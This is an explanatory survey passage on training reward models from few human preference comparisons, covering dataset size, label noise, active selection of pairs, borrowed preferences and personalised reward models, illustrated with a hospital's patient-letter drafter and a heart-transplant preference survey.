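Adding comparisons often made no difference to the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. The dataset the comparisons came from mattered more than their number. UltraFeedback was the best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A reward model can keep improving at predicting one group's choices between one system's outputs without improving at judging other outputs.

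Shen and colleagues also reversed some of the labels at random to test the models' robustness to noise. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, which the paper describes as fairly robust. But guessing scores 50%, so a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy while losing about a third of its advantage over chance. These models were also fitted to thousands of comparisons, so the errors could average out more than they would in a model fitted to 400.

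Larger datasets have not settled whether accuracy keeps rising with more comparisons. Shen and colleagues cite Meta's work on Llama 2, where accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, however, trained its final models only on a curated subset of 26 million pairs. More comparisons are likely to help if they are well labeled and involve outputs similar to those the model will judge, but adding whatever is available is much less reliable.

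### Whether the threshold still holds

All the curves so far come from language models that are several generations old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to Gao's experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They fitted Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then used each fitted model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score each one reached.

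They report no threshold. The gain rose smoothly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models, this relation explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, about three of which were at or below 2,000 comparisons. If the gain had been flat up to 2,000 comparisons and then risen steadily, a straight line on the same scale would have explained only about 96%.

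The evidence for a smooth relation is weaker when judges make mistakes. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of them were reversed, and the explained variation fell to 95.1%. Accuracy could therefore still be flat at first. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the smooth relation appears.

Their smallest dataset is also a poor match for the hospital's. It had 600 comparisons but covered only two prompts, because they collected 300 for each, and the model made a single training update on it. The hospital's 400 comparisons cover many different patients' notes, which should teach a model more about letters in general. This experiment makes a universal threshold at 2,000 comparisons look unlikely, but it can't show how accurate a model fitted to 400 human comparisons would be.

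The closest result for human comparisons comes from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models on MultiPref. In this dataset, 227 crowdworkers judged chatbot responses, with four judgements for each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives its size as 9,413 pairs. ResponseRank treats agreement among the four judges as a sign of how strong a preference is. With that information, a reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the score of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2.

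That saving came from a dataset of several thousand pairs, each judged four times, so we can infer little from it about what 400 single judgements would give. RewardBench 2 also tests outputs unlike those in the training data, so a hospital that only wants to improve its current drafter would learn more from measuring accuracy on new pairs from the same source as its training data.

More recently, Kaufmann and colleagues found that their ordinary model did best on held-out MultiPref pairs after two passes over the data and on RewardBench 2 after three. The extra gain on RewardBench 2 came mostly from one category, which tests whether a response sticks to the prompt. Repetition can help a little, but the best number of passes depends on the test, and a team that tunes it on 100 held-out comparisons will mostly be fitting noise.

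The same paper includes simulations with far fewer comparisons. A small neural network learned from 50 comparisons between objects, each described by 20 numbers. In the noisy versions, about 8% of the choices were wrong. The main method also used simulated response times, on the theory that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. Even when the researchers shuffled those times to remove any useful information, the network predicted new choices better than chance. Chen's simulated running robot, with 100 comparisons, is a similar case. When a few numbers describe everything that matters, learning can start with far fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

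So the threshold is not a general rule. A current language model fitted to 400 human comparisons on one narrow task may well beat chance. The margin is harder to estimate, because published curves for current models provide very little information about held-out accuracy between 100 and 5,000 human comparisons.

The number of comparisons is also an imperfect guide to accuracy, because some comparisons are much more informative than others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) tests this with a linear score on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the kind of model for which the bounds in the previous section were derived. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt, took the best according to another reward model, and paired it with either a random one or the worst. A model fitted to 2,048 such pairs was as accurate as one fitted to 8,192 pairs made from only two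 responses each. The benefit was largest with few comparisons. The same broad pattern appeared with Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models, though results for small datasets varied more from run to run.

A fourfold saving would help the hospital more than doubling its budget two more times. But the experiment had a reward model that could already identify the best of the 16 responses. The hospital would need a cheaper way to find promising pairs before asking a clinician to judge them.

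## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

The hospital team took its 500 pairs from the drafts as they came, without selecting them carefully. If it can collect another hundred comparisons, it could choose the pairs deliberately. The usual method is active learning, which involves fitting a model to the answers so far, using it to pick the next questions, collecting the answers and refitting. The theory is decades old and fairly clear, but tests on language models have given conflicting results about how many comparisons the method saves.

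### What one answer reveals

Take a linear score again, and let z be the difference between the features of letters A and B. If a clinician prefers A with probability p, the Fisher information of the comparison is

p(1−p) z zᵀ

The Fisher information matrix of a comparison measures how precisely its answer lets us estimate the weights. Adding these matrices over all the comparisons and inverting the sum gives a matrix whose diagonal entries are the approximate variances of the fitted weights.

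The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so for the same z an even contest tells the team about five times as much as a lopsided one. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is. (This is a different Shen from the one who compared public datasets.)

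But a pair can also be even because its letters are almost identical. If two drafts differ only by a comma, a person is about equally likely to choose either one, and the answer provides almost no information because the difference z is close to zero. Halving every difference between two letters cuts zzᵀ to a quarter.

When two letters differ in only one attribute, a larger difference increases z but makes the answer more predictable. If the attribute creates a score gap of u, the information about its weight is proportional to u²p(1−p). This peaks at a gap of 2.4 points, where the better letter wins 92% of the time. A gap of 1 point gives less than half as much information, and a gap of 0.1 gives less than 1%. The best questions involve a trade-off, such as choosing between a plainly written letter that omits the follow-up date and a dense one that includes it. The letters differ a lot,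 but p can still be near 0.5 because the differences cancel out in the score.

### D-optimal design step by step

With more than one weight to learn, the team needs a way to rate a whole set of comparisons. D-optimal design picks the set whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid, and its volume shrinks as the determinant grows.

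Suppose there are two features, length and warmth, and preferences are weak enough that p stays near 0.5. The team can ask for ten comparisons, each between two letters that differ by one unit in length, warmth, or both.

| Ten comparisons | Information on length | Information on warmth | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All differ in length only | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Five in length only, five in warmth only | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
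| All differ in both; the longer letter is warmer in five and colder in five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The last plan gives twice as much information about each weight as the second, because every answer bears on both.

For a language model, Shen and colleagues apply the idea in rounds:

1. Generate several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and list the possible pairs.
2. Run each response through the current reward model and take the numbers that enter its last layer as the features. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives z.
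3. Use the current scores to estimate p for each pair.
4. Choose the batch of pairs that makes the determinant largest.
5. Have people judge the batch, retrain the whole model and start again.

Checking every possible batch in step 4 would take far too long, but the effect of a single pair is easy to calculate. If M is the information collected so far, adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

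1 + p(1−p) zᵀM⁻¹z

zᵀM⁻¹z is the variance of the model's predicted score gap for that pair, so the rule favours pairs whose gap the model can't yet predict well. For example, if M is 3.25 for length and 1 for warmth, another question about length alone multiplies the determinant by 1.08, and one about warmth alone by 1.25.

With fewer comparisons than features, the determinant is zero whichever comparisons the team picks. The Bayesian version avoids this by adding a constant to the diagonal of M, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are probably small. To choose batches quickly, Shen and colleagues start from the whole pool, calculate how much each pair contributes to its determinant, and keep the pairs that contribute most. This method rates each pair separately, so it can select two near-duplicates.

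### Where chosen pairs did better

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the labels came from gold reward models. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. The reward model being trained was a small network on top of fixed text features. Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which also counted the information from earlier rounds, ranked new responses best and varied least over five runs. Both did better with small batches and frequent retraining, which suits a hospital whose clinicians judge a few pairs a week.

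Most methods also improved when a pair could contain responses to different prompts. A gold reward model can score these pairs as easily as any others, but a clinician would have to judge whether a letter about one patient's rash is better than a letter about another patient's biopsy. That is a stranger question, and the answers would probably be noisier.

The team could also plan all its questions before anyone answers. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) does this for ranking 100 answers to one question. That allows 4,950 possible questions if people compare two answers at a time, and about 17 trillion if they rank ten. The paper uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which starts with a probability for each question and, at each step, shifts some probability to the question that would raise the determinant fastest. Its version searches only a random sample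 of questions at each step, and the final plan concentrates on a small number of questions.

With 100 to 1,000 simulated answers, the planned questions produced better rankings than uniformly random ones on all three datasets. On one of them, the researchers report needing about a tenth as many answers. The simulations favored the method because the simulated judges followed exactly the linear model it assumes. The planned questions also beat random ones on two datasets with real rankings, though the answers there contained no noise. A simpler method, which clustered the questions and asked a typical one from each cluster, did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse.

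D-optimal design has a weakness when the goal is only to predict winners. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that it considers how uncertain each score gap is and ignores whether the winner is already clear. Suppose the model puts one gap at 3 ± 2 points and another at 0.2 ± 1. The first is more uncertain, but its whole range lies above zero, so more answers won't change the prediction. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the largest value of

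uncertainty − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second. They prove that this can save a great deal in a simple case. There are d weights, each pair tests one of them, and all the weights equal 1 except for one small weight ε. A rule that looks only at uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² answers, whereas theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 against 110, before constants and logarithms.

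They then tested the rule on the human choices in Anthropic's data, using a linear score on frozen features and choosing 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Picking the pairs closest to 50–50 started slowly and caught up. The new rule also tended to do better when the fitted models were used to pick the best of eight new responses, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

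Zhao and Jun's goal gives every pair equal importance. A team using the scores to train a policy also cares about the size of the gaps between scores, and it loses little if the model misjudges a near tie. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pairs of responses with large gaps in quality. They collected responses from 30 language models and scored them with an ensemble, a group of small networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the scores are. One of their methods draws two plausible sets of scores from the ensemble, then pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other. An LLM judge labelled the pair. Their two methods for finding large gaps matched or beat earlier ways of building preference data with as little as one-sixth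 of the labels.

This fits the Fisher information better than it first appears. Responses from 30 models of very different sizes vary widely, so z is large, and as the one-attribute case shows, a pair in which one response has a 92% chance of being preferred can be more informative than a near tie. The hospital's letters all come from one drafter and resemble each other much more than those responses do.

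### Best-of-N labels and what they cost

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, the source of the fourfold saving in the last section, also analyses why wide pairs help. Suppose someone draws N letters, keeps the best and pairs it with a separate random draw. Let F₁ and F₂ be the shares of letters that are no better than the first and second of any two letters. The reward model then learns a score gap between those two of roughly (N−1) ln(F₁/F₂). For letters at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the gap is 0.6 points when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16.

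The drawback of a larger N is that the compared pairs are less varied, which lowers connectivity. When N is 16, the winner comes from the worse half of the drafts once in 65,536 draws, so the data contain almost no comparisons between two poor letters. In a synthetic test, larger N was more accurate with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. This reversal did not appear with the real prompts. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* recommends a large N when labels are the bottleneck.

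That advice is based on the number of finished pairs and leaves out the comparisons needed to make them. The paper gives log₂ N as the number of comparisons needed to find the best of N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Sixteen letters take 4 rounds and 15 comparisons, because every letter except the winner has to lose once. At that rate, the 2,048 best-of-16 pairs that matched 8,192 ordinary pairs would need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the ordinary pairs. Even a clinician who could pick the best of 16 after reading each letter once would have to read twice as many letters in total as for the ordinary pairs.

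The tournament's other comparisons could also be used as training data. People may be able to spot the best of 16 images at a glance, but for patient letters, a large N is worthwhile only if something cheaper than a clinician first narrows down the drafts. The current reward model could pick the drafts likely to be best and worst, as in Melikidze's method, and the clinician would then compare only those two for each set of notes. A reward model trained on 400 comparisons will often pick the wrong drafts, but the clinician's answer is still a valid comparison.

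The team can also change which drafts go into the pool. According to the same analysis, the gap the model learns between two letters grows with the share of drafts whose quality falls between them. In the researchers' experiment, adding low-scoring responses to a safety dataset's pool raised accuracy on safety comparisons, and adding high-scoring ones lowered it. So a hospital that mainly wants to catch bad letters shouldn't fill its comparisons with polished drafts.

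Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, changed the pool of responses by generating them as a tree, so that several share an opening and then branch. A judgement about one response can then also inform the scores of others with the same opening. They drew pairs at random from the finished responses. On three language tasks, the resulting models won 65% of matches on average against models trained in other ways. The hospital could try this without building a selection system.

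### Where random choice did as well

Other studies found no gain from active selection. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a two-part rule that many later papers cite or adapt. It favours prompts for which the language model's outputs are most uncertain, and response pairs with the largest gap between the model's implied scores. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that rule against random choice in direct preference optimisation, with fresh responses generated by the policy throughout training. The tests used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

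Active selection did not consistently improve how often the trained policy beat its starting point. With a strong reward model as judge, one policy won 50–60% of the time however its pairs were chosen. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the same policy did worse with active selection. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long. The extra time would matter little to a hospital whose clinicians need ten minutes per comparison, but the lack of consistent improvement would still be a problem.

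Oh and colleagues did find that active selection can better preserve a model's general abilities. When they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless using randomly chosen pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models. Random selection may therefore be riskier for a model prone to collapse, even when it is just as good on average.

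*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reported an earlier disappointing result on real human comparisons of summaries. The researchers trained an ensemble and picked the pairs on which its members disagreed most, but found no significant improvement. In a synthetic test where they could check the ensemble's uncertainty estimates, these tracked the true uncertainty only weakly. That probably explains the lack of improvement, since a selection rule based on poor uncertainty estimates can't do much better than random selection. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) responds to this weakness by adding a second criterion, which favours prompts unlike those already labelled.

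The evidence closest to the hospital's dataset size comes from research on translation. Earlier studies had found that active selection fails to beat random choice on various language generation tasks with 100 to 500 examples. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*. They found that neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the training examples correlated with performance on new text. The order of the examples and their interaction with the pretraining data mattered more. Translation examples are not preferences, but a reward model fine-tuned on 400 comparisons could well have the same problem.

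The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Oh and colleagues tried a single rule, half of which favors pairs with large score gaps, an approach that did worse than D-optimal design in Shen's experiments. Their candidate pairs also came from one policy, while Melikidze's came from 30 models. The studies with the clearest gains mostly kept the text features fixed and fitted only a small model on top, which is the setting optimal design was made for. Fine-tuning a whole network changes the features after each batch, so the earlier calculation of which comparisons are informative no longer quite applies.

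The favourable studies introduced or adapted the winning methods themselves, which is a reason to discount their margins a little. For the hospital, random choice is a reasonable default, with near-identical drafts removed and the pairs spread across departments. If the hospital fits a linear score to frozen features, Zhao and Jun's rule takes little enough computation to try. Either way, the 100 held-out comparisons should be a random sample, because accuracy on specially chosen pairs would not show how well the model does on ordinary ones.

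### Forty questions about heart transplants

Careful questioning saved far more in the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues. The United States is reviewing how it allocates donor hearts. Earlier surveys on organ allocation typically asked which of two patients should have priority, but Zilberstein's team asked people which results they wanted from the whole system and left the choice of rules to an optimiser. They described the system by six outcomes:

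- average life-years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among waitlisted patients who don't get a transplant
- the share of waitlisted patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically harder to match
- the average distance a heart travels

Each question showed two invented profiles side by side. In one example, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A and more life-years per heart (10.4 instead of 9.7), but a lower transplant rate for disadvantaged patients (57.2% instead of 62.6%). Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

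The algorithm assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, with weights that add up to 1. If someone prefers A to B, A must have the higher weighted sum, which rules out every set of weights on one side of a plane. The algorithm begins with a cutting-plane method, which designs each question so that this plane passes through the centre of the remaining sets of weights. Either answer then rules out a large part of them.

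With only two outcomes, this is a binary search for the first outcome's weight. The first question tests whether that weight is more than half. If it is, the next question compares one unit of the first outcome with three of the second, which tests whether the weight is above 0.75. Five questions narrow the weight to a range of about 0.03. Each question is a near tie between two very different options, the kind of trade-off that has high Fisher information.

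With six outcomes, cutting planes can stall before reaching the desired precision. After at most 30 questions, the algorithm therefore switches to sieving:

1. It lays out a fine grid of millions of possible profiles, constructed so that the profile a person likes best reveals that person's weights.
2. It discards every profile that the earlier answers show can't be the favourite.
3. It takes a random sample of the rest and asks enough questions to sort them.
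4. It uses that order to discard more profiles without asking about them, and repeats until it can identify the favourite.

Sieving has a proven limit on the expected number of questions if the answers contain no errors. In simulations with six outcomes, sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at the higher levels of precision, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. Combining them took fewer questions than either. Randomly chosen questions did not reach the target within 250 questions. An existing method was about as fast as the combination, which had 30% less error when the simulated people made mistakes.

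Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the real survey, answering 17 to 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded people who gave up, which happened after 8.3 questions on average, so the results describe people who were willing to finish.

Each participant then answered ten random test questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly, or 80.0% without the "too close to call" answers, which the model almost always gets wrong because it predicts a tie only when two options score exactly the same. Many of the mistakes were near misses, and accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers accepted any prediction within 0.1 of agreeing with the answer, although this tolerance can only raise the figure. Ten questions per person can't show whether the remaining errors came from inconsistent answers or nonlinear preferences.

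To check whether the linear model had missed anything, the researchers gave three language models the participants' answers and written explanations. For the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the linear model was right 82.3% of the time. The language models were right 64.6% to 73.1% of the time without the linear model's fitted weights, and at most 79.2% with them. The best language model was therefore only four answers out of 130 behind the linear model, which makes them roughly level. The explanations don't seem to have contained much that the weights had missed.

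On average, participants gave life-years a weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28, and each of the others 0.12 or less. In a simulation based on US records from 2019, an allocation policy trained on these averages achieved 95% of the utility of a planner with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current rules. But a policy that only maximised life-years reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing all six weights precisely.

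Forty answers were enough because the model had only five unknowns, since its six weights add up to 1. That gives eight answers per unknown, whereas the hospital's 400 comparisons provide about one answer for every ten weights in a linear model with 4,096 features. The transplant researchers could also invent any profile they needed and knew exactly how two profiles differed. But such a small model can't represent anything outside the six outcomes, or a preference such as caring about distance only beyond 1,000 miles.

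## Borrowing from pretraining, other people and synthetic data

The heart-transplant survey could stop after about 40 answers per person because the researchers had already decided which six outcomes might matter. Nobody has such a list for patient letters. The hospital team can instead draw on a language model's pretraining, other people's choices, or computer-generated comparisons. Each replaces the missing answers with an assumption, and the assumptions fail in different ways.

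### Scoring heads on fixed embeddings

The easiest thing to borrow is a language model's representation of text. The team keeps the model frozen and fits only a small scoring head to its features, which together are called an embedding. This assumes that pretraining has already produced embeddings from which a simple function can identify what clinicians like.

With little data, training a small head on a pretrained model's embeddings can work about as well as fine-tuning the whole network. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, fitted reward models to 1,000 human comparisons, used each model to pick the best of 16 responses, and scored the picks with a gold reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a small head on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings scored 1.43, compared with 1.49 for full fine-tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, the head scored 0.78 and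 full fine-tuning scored 0.69. The head still needed enough labels, and scored only 0.68 on the first dataset when trained on 100 comparisons instead of 1,000.

The embeddings also have to be good. *OR Else* (2026) describes a head with about a million parameters on a compressed one-billion-parameter Llama model. After three passes over 8,000 comparisons, the head correctly predicted only 60–61% of the comparisons it had been trained on, and accuracy on new pairs is usually lower. Because it fit even its training data poorly, the problem was probably the features or the training rather than a shortage of data.

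Fitting a linear head on 4,096 features to only 400 comparisons also requires an assumption about its weights, such as that only a few matter. Trying every set of ten features would give the best error guarantee, but there are about 4 × 10²⁹ such sets. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* analyses a practical alternative, the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. Halving the upper bound on its squared error takes twice as many comparisons if the compared pairs vary enough in the right directions, and four times as many otherwise. But a preference for short letters may be spread over thousands of a language model's features, in which case the lasso's assumption is wrong.

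### Preferences learned elsewhere

The team could also start from a reward model already fitted to other people's comparisons. This assumes that clinicians want roughly what those people wanted.

Two papers on personalisation allow a rough estimate of how many comparisons borrowed preferences can replace. Both tested models on 20 Reddit annotators whose choices were not used in training. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that a public reward model predicted 57.3% of these annotators' choices without training on any comparisons from the other annotators. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) started from a plain 0.6-billion-parameter language model, which was right 51.8% of the time. Fitting it to 2,000 comparisons raised that to 59.0%. Borrowed preferences therefore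 gave most of the accuracy gain that 2,000 comparisons did, although the public reward model was also much larger.

*WorldPM* (2025) scaled up this kind of pretraining to about 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, using votes in place of judgements. Some of what the models learned carried over well between topics. A model trained only on the mathematics forum did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on all the forums. As the data grew, the models got steadily better at rejecting answers that contained factual errors or missed the question.

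Their loss on subjective preferences, measured against crowdworkers' votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's verdicts, soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The researchers suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with the judges' on matters such as length. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy when voters had preferred the shorter answer rose only slowly with more data.

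For the hospital, pretraining of this kind should help a reward model detect a letter that gets the diagnosis wrong. It won't teach the model whether these clinicians like short letters, and it may introduce a bias towards long ones that the 400 comparisons would have to correct. The smallest dataset used to fine-tune the WorldPM models had about 7,000 comparisons, so the hospital's dataset is far below the range tested.

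### One person's taste as a blend

Preferences also differ within a group, and both extremes, one model for everyone and a separate model for each person, can fail. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a reward model pooled over all users was no better than random selection at choosing outputs on one task. On another task, models fitted to each user separately did worse than the pooled model.

Reward factorisation is a compromise. It writes person u's reward as

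r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a short list of basis scores that everyone shares, and w_u is a list of weights, one per basis score, that belongs to one person. Developers learn φ from many people's comparisons and then freeze it. For a new person they fit only w_u, with the same logistic loss as before.

Suppose the basis scores measure brevity, warmth and completeness. A surgeon has weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and a paediatrician has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Letter A is two points better than letter B on brevity, two points worse on warmth and equally complete. The surgeon's score gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, so the surgeon should choose A 77% of the time. The paediatrician's gap is −1.0, which gives 27%. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a gap of 0.1 and a prediction of 52%, which is far from both doctors' rates.

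This method needs fewer answers because it has fewer unknowns to estimate. With six basis scores, 50 answers provide about eight per weight. The developers learn the six scores from data, so nobody has to name them in advance. The method makes up for the missing labels by assuming that the new person's taste is a blend of tastes already found in other people.

Bose and colleagues built the simplest version, LoRe. It takes 4,096-number embeddings from a frozen public reward model and learns a linear map from them to the basis scores. Each person's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. They tested it on three groups of new people:

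- Simulated people who gave 9 answers each. LoRe predicted 93.3% of their later choices, against 86.4% for a single shared model.
- Reddit annotators who gave 50 answers each. LoRe reached 66.7% and the shared model 64.3%.
- Participants in PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries who rated chatbots, with about four answers each. LoRe reached 71.0% and the shared model 61.0%.

The first result is a best case because each simulated person's choices followed a weighted average of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights adding up to 1, which is exactly what LoRe assumes. The PRISM gain is surprisingly large. Four answers appear to raise accuracy by ten points, even though they carry at most four bits, enough to sort people into 16 types if no answer is ever wrong.

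*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a similar method that allows negative weights and also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer, PReF finds the direction in which the person's weights are most uncertain, using the same measure of uncertainty as D-optimal design, and generates two responses that differ in that direction. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Training a separate model for each user required about 25 times as many answers as PReF. With 40 answers per person, using more than six basis scores added little.

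PReF was also tested with 28 human volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of responses, and the system used their weights to personalise GPT-4o's answers to 15 further prompts. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging because the basis scores came entirely from language models role-playing as users. However, the test measured whether people liked the outputs, and a model can do well on it while mispredicting many individual choices.

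### Tracking uncertainty about a person

Four or even 15 answers leave a person's weights uncertain, and LoRe and PReF both make their predictions from a single best estimate. Lee and colleagues keep track of the uncertainty in a method called VRF:

1. A network turns each of the person's answers into a bell curve over a shared map of preferences. The centre marks where the answer places the person, and the width shows how vague the answer is.
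2. The method multiplies the curves together, so precise answers count for more and the combined curve narrows as answers accumulate.
3. Each basis score has its own curve on the map. The closer it lies to the person's, the more weight it gets.
4. If the basis scores with substantial weight disagree about a pair, the method moves its prediction towards 50%.

Suppose two basis scores have equal weight. One is 4 points higher for letter A than for the other letter, and the second is the same for both. The average gap is 2 points, which would normally mean an 88% chance of choosing A. The variance of the gap is 4, so VRF divides the average by √(1 + 4π/8), or about 1.6, which lowers the predicted chance to 78%.

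On PRISM, this improved calibration, reducing the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies from 8.4 percentage points with a single shared model to 2.7. With Reddit annotators, calibration improved when the earlier annotators supplied 100 comparisons each but got slightly worse when they supplied 150.

Lee and colleagues also reran LoRe on the same three datasets and got results quite different from the original paper's. The table shows accuracy on new people. The Reddit row uses 150 comparisons from each earlier annotator.

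| New people | Shared model, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared model, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues | VRF, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Reddit | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

In the reruns, LoRe was worse than no personalisation on two of the three datasets. PReF did even worse with the simulated people. It predicted 94.4% of choices for people in its training data but only 81.1% for new people, nine points below the shared model. This may be partly because PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs, and these datasets have little such overlap.

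Authors rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and Lee's team fine-tuned a small language model, whereas Bose's team used frozen embeddings from a strong reward model, which LoRe may depend on. But VRF itself beat a shared model by only 1.4 points on PRISM and 2.0 on Reddit. For real people who have each given a handful of answers, it is safer to expect a gain of one or two points than ten. A hospital that wanted to try any of these methods would benefit from having several clinicians judge some of the same pairs, since its current 500 comparisons include no pairs judged by more than one clinician.

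### Tastes outside the basis

Factorisation fails more fundamentally when the new person's preferences aren't a weighted mix of earlier people's preferences. More answers from that person don't fix this, because no set of weights can reproduce their preferences.

LoRe requires weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, so the predicted gap between two letters is a weighted average of the gaps in the basis scores. Suppose three basis scores favour the warmer of two letters by 2, 1 and 0.5 points. Whatever the weights, the predicted gap lies between 0.5 and 2, so the model gives the warmer letter a 62% to 88% chance of winning. If a consultant finds such letters patronising and rejects them nearly every time, the model will be wrong about nearly all of those choices, however many of the consultant's answers it is fitted to.

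PReF's negative weights can represent that consultant, but not someone who cares about a feature missing from the basis. For example, a neurologist might give plain wording one point and advice about driving two points, when the earlier clinicians never cared about driving and no basis score reflects it. Letter A is one unit plainer than letter B but leaves out the driving advice. The neurologist's true gap is 1 − 2 = −1, so they choose A 27% of the time. The fitted model accounts only for the plainer wording and predicts A. Because the neurologist's choices based on driving advice look like random mistakes, the model may attribute them to carelessness.

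Published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well these methods work for such people, because the benchmarks usually split one population at random into earlier and new users, so a new user resembles many of the earlier ones. PReF is a partial exception because it tested real volunteers instead of simulated users, but they judged general chatbot answers, where obvious attributes such as length and formality explain much of what people prefer. A hospital that borrowed basis scores from crowdworkers would have to generalize further than PReF did.

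### Reward models that read examples

A newer approach drops the explicit weights. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to take a few example comparisons as input alongside the pair it has to evaluate. They adapt it to a new person by changing the examples, without retraining the network. This assumes that training on many sets of examples enables the network to infer a standard from the examples it is given.

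For each pair of responses, the model outputs the probability that the first wins and a measure of how much evidence supports that probability. Together these define a beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown probability. If the mean is 75%, the standard deviation is 19 percentage points when the evidence is worth 4 observations and 7 when it is worth 40. During training, a penalty pulls the belief towards complete ignorance, but it weakens as the number of examples grows. At the penalty strength the researchers chose, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 92% with one example and 99.4% with 16, so training on a single comparison does not push the model to certainty.

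On RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and mathematics, the steerable reward model averaged 60.5% accuracy with one example and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary fixed reward model scored 70.2% with none. So when responses are judged by the usual standard, 64 examples make the steerable model only about as accurate as a fixed one.

It does better when the standard is unusual. The researchers reversed the examples' labels to favour harmful or dishonest responses, and the model followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. A fixed reward model can't do this, and LoRe's weights couldn't either if all its basis scores agreed. The researchers also reversed only some of the labels and checked whether the model switched its verdicts in the same proportion. With 64 examples, it was off by 7.6 percentage points on average. Reversing a familiar standard is probably easier than learning an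 unfamiliar one, so the model might still fail to learn the standard of the neurologist who cares about driving advice.

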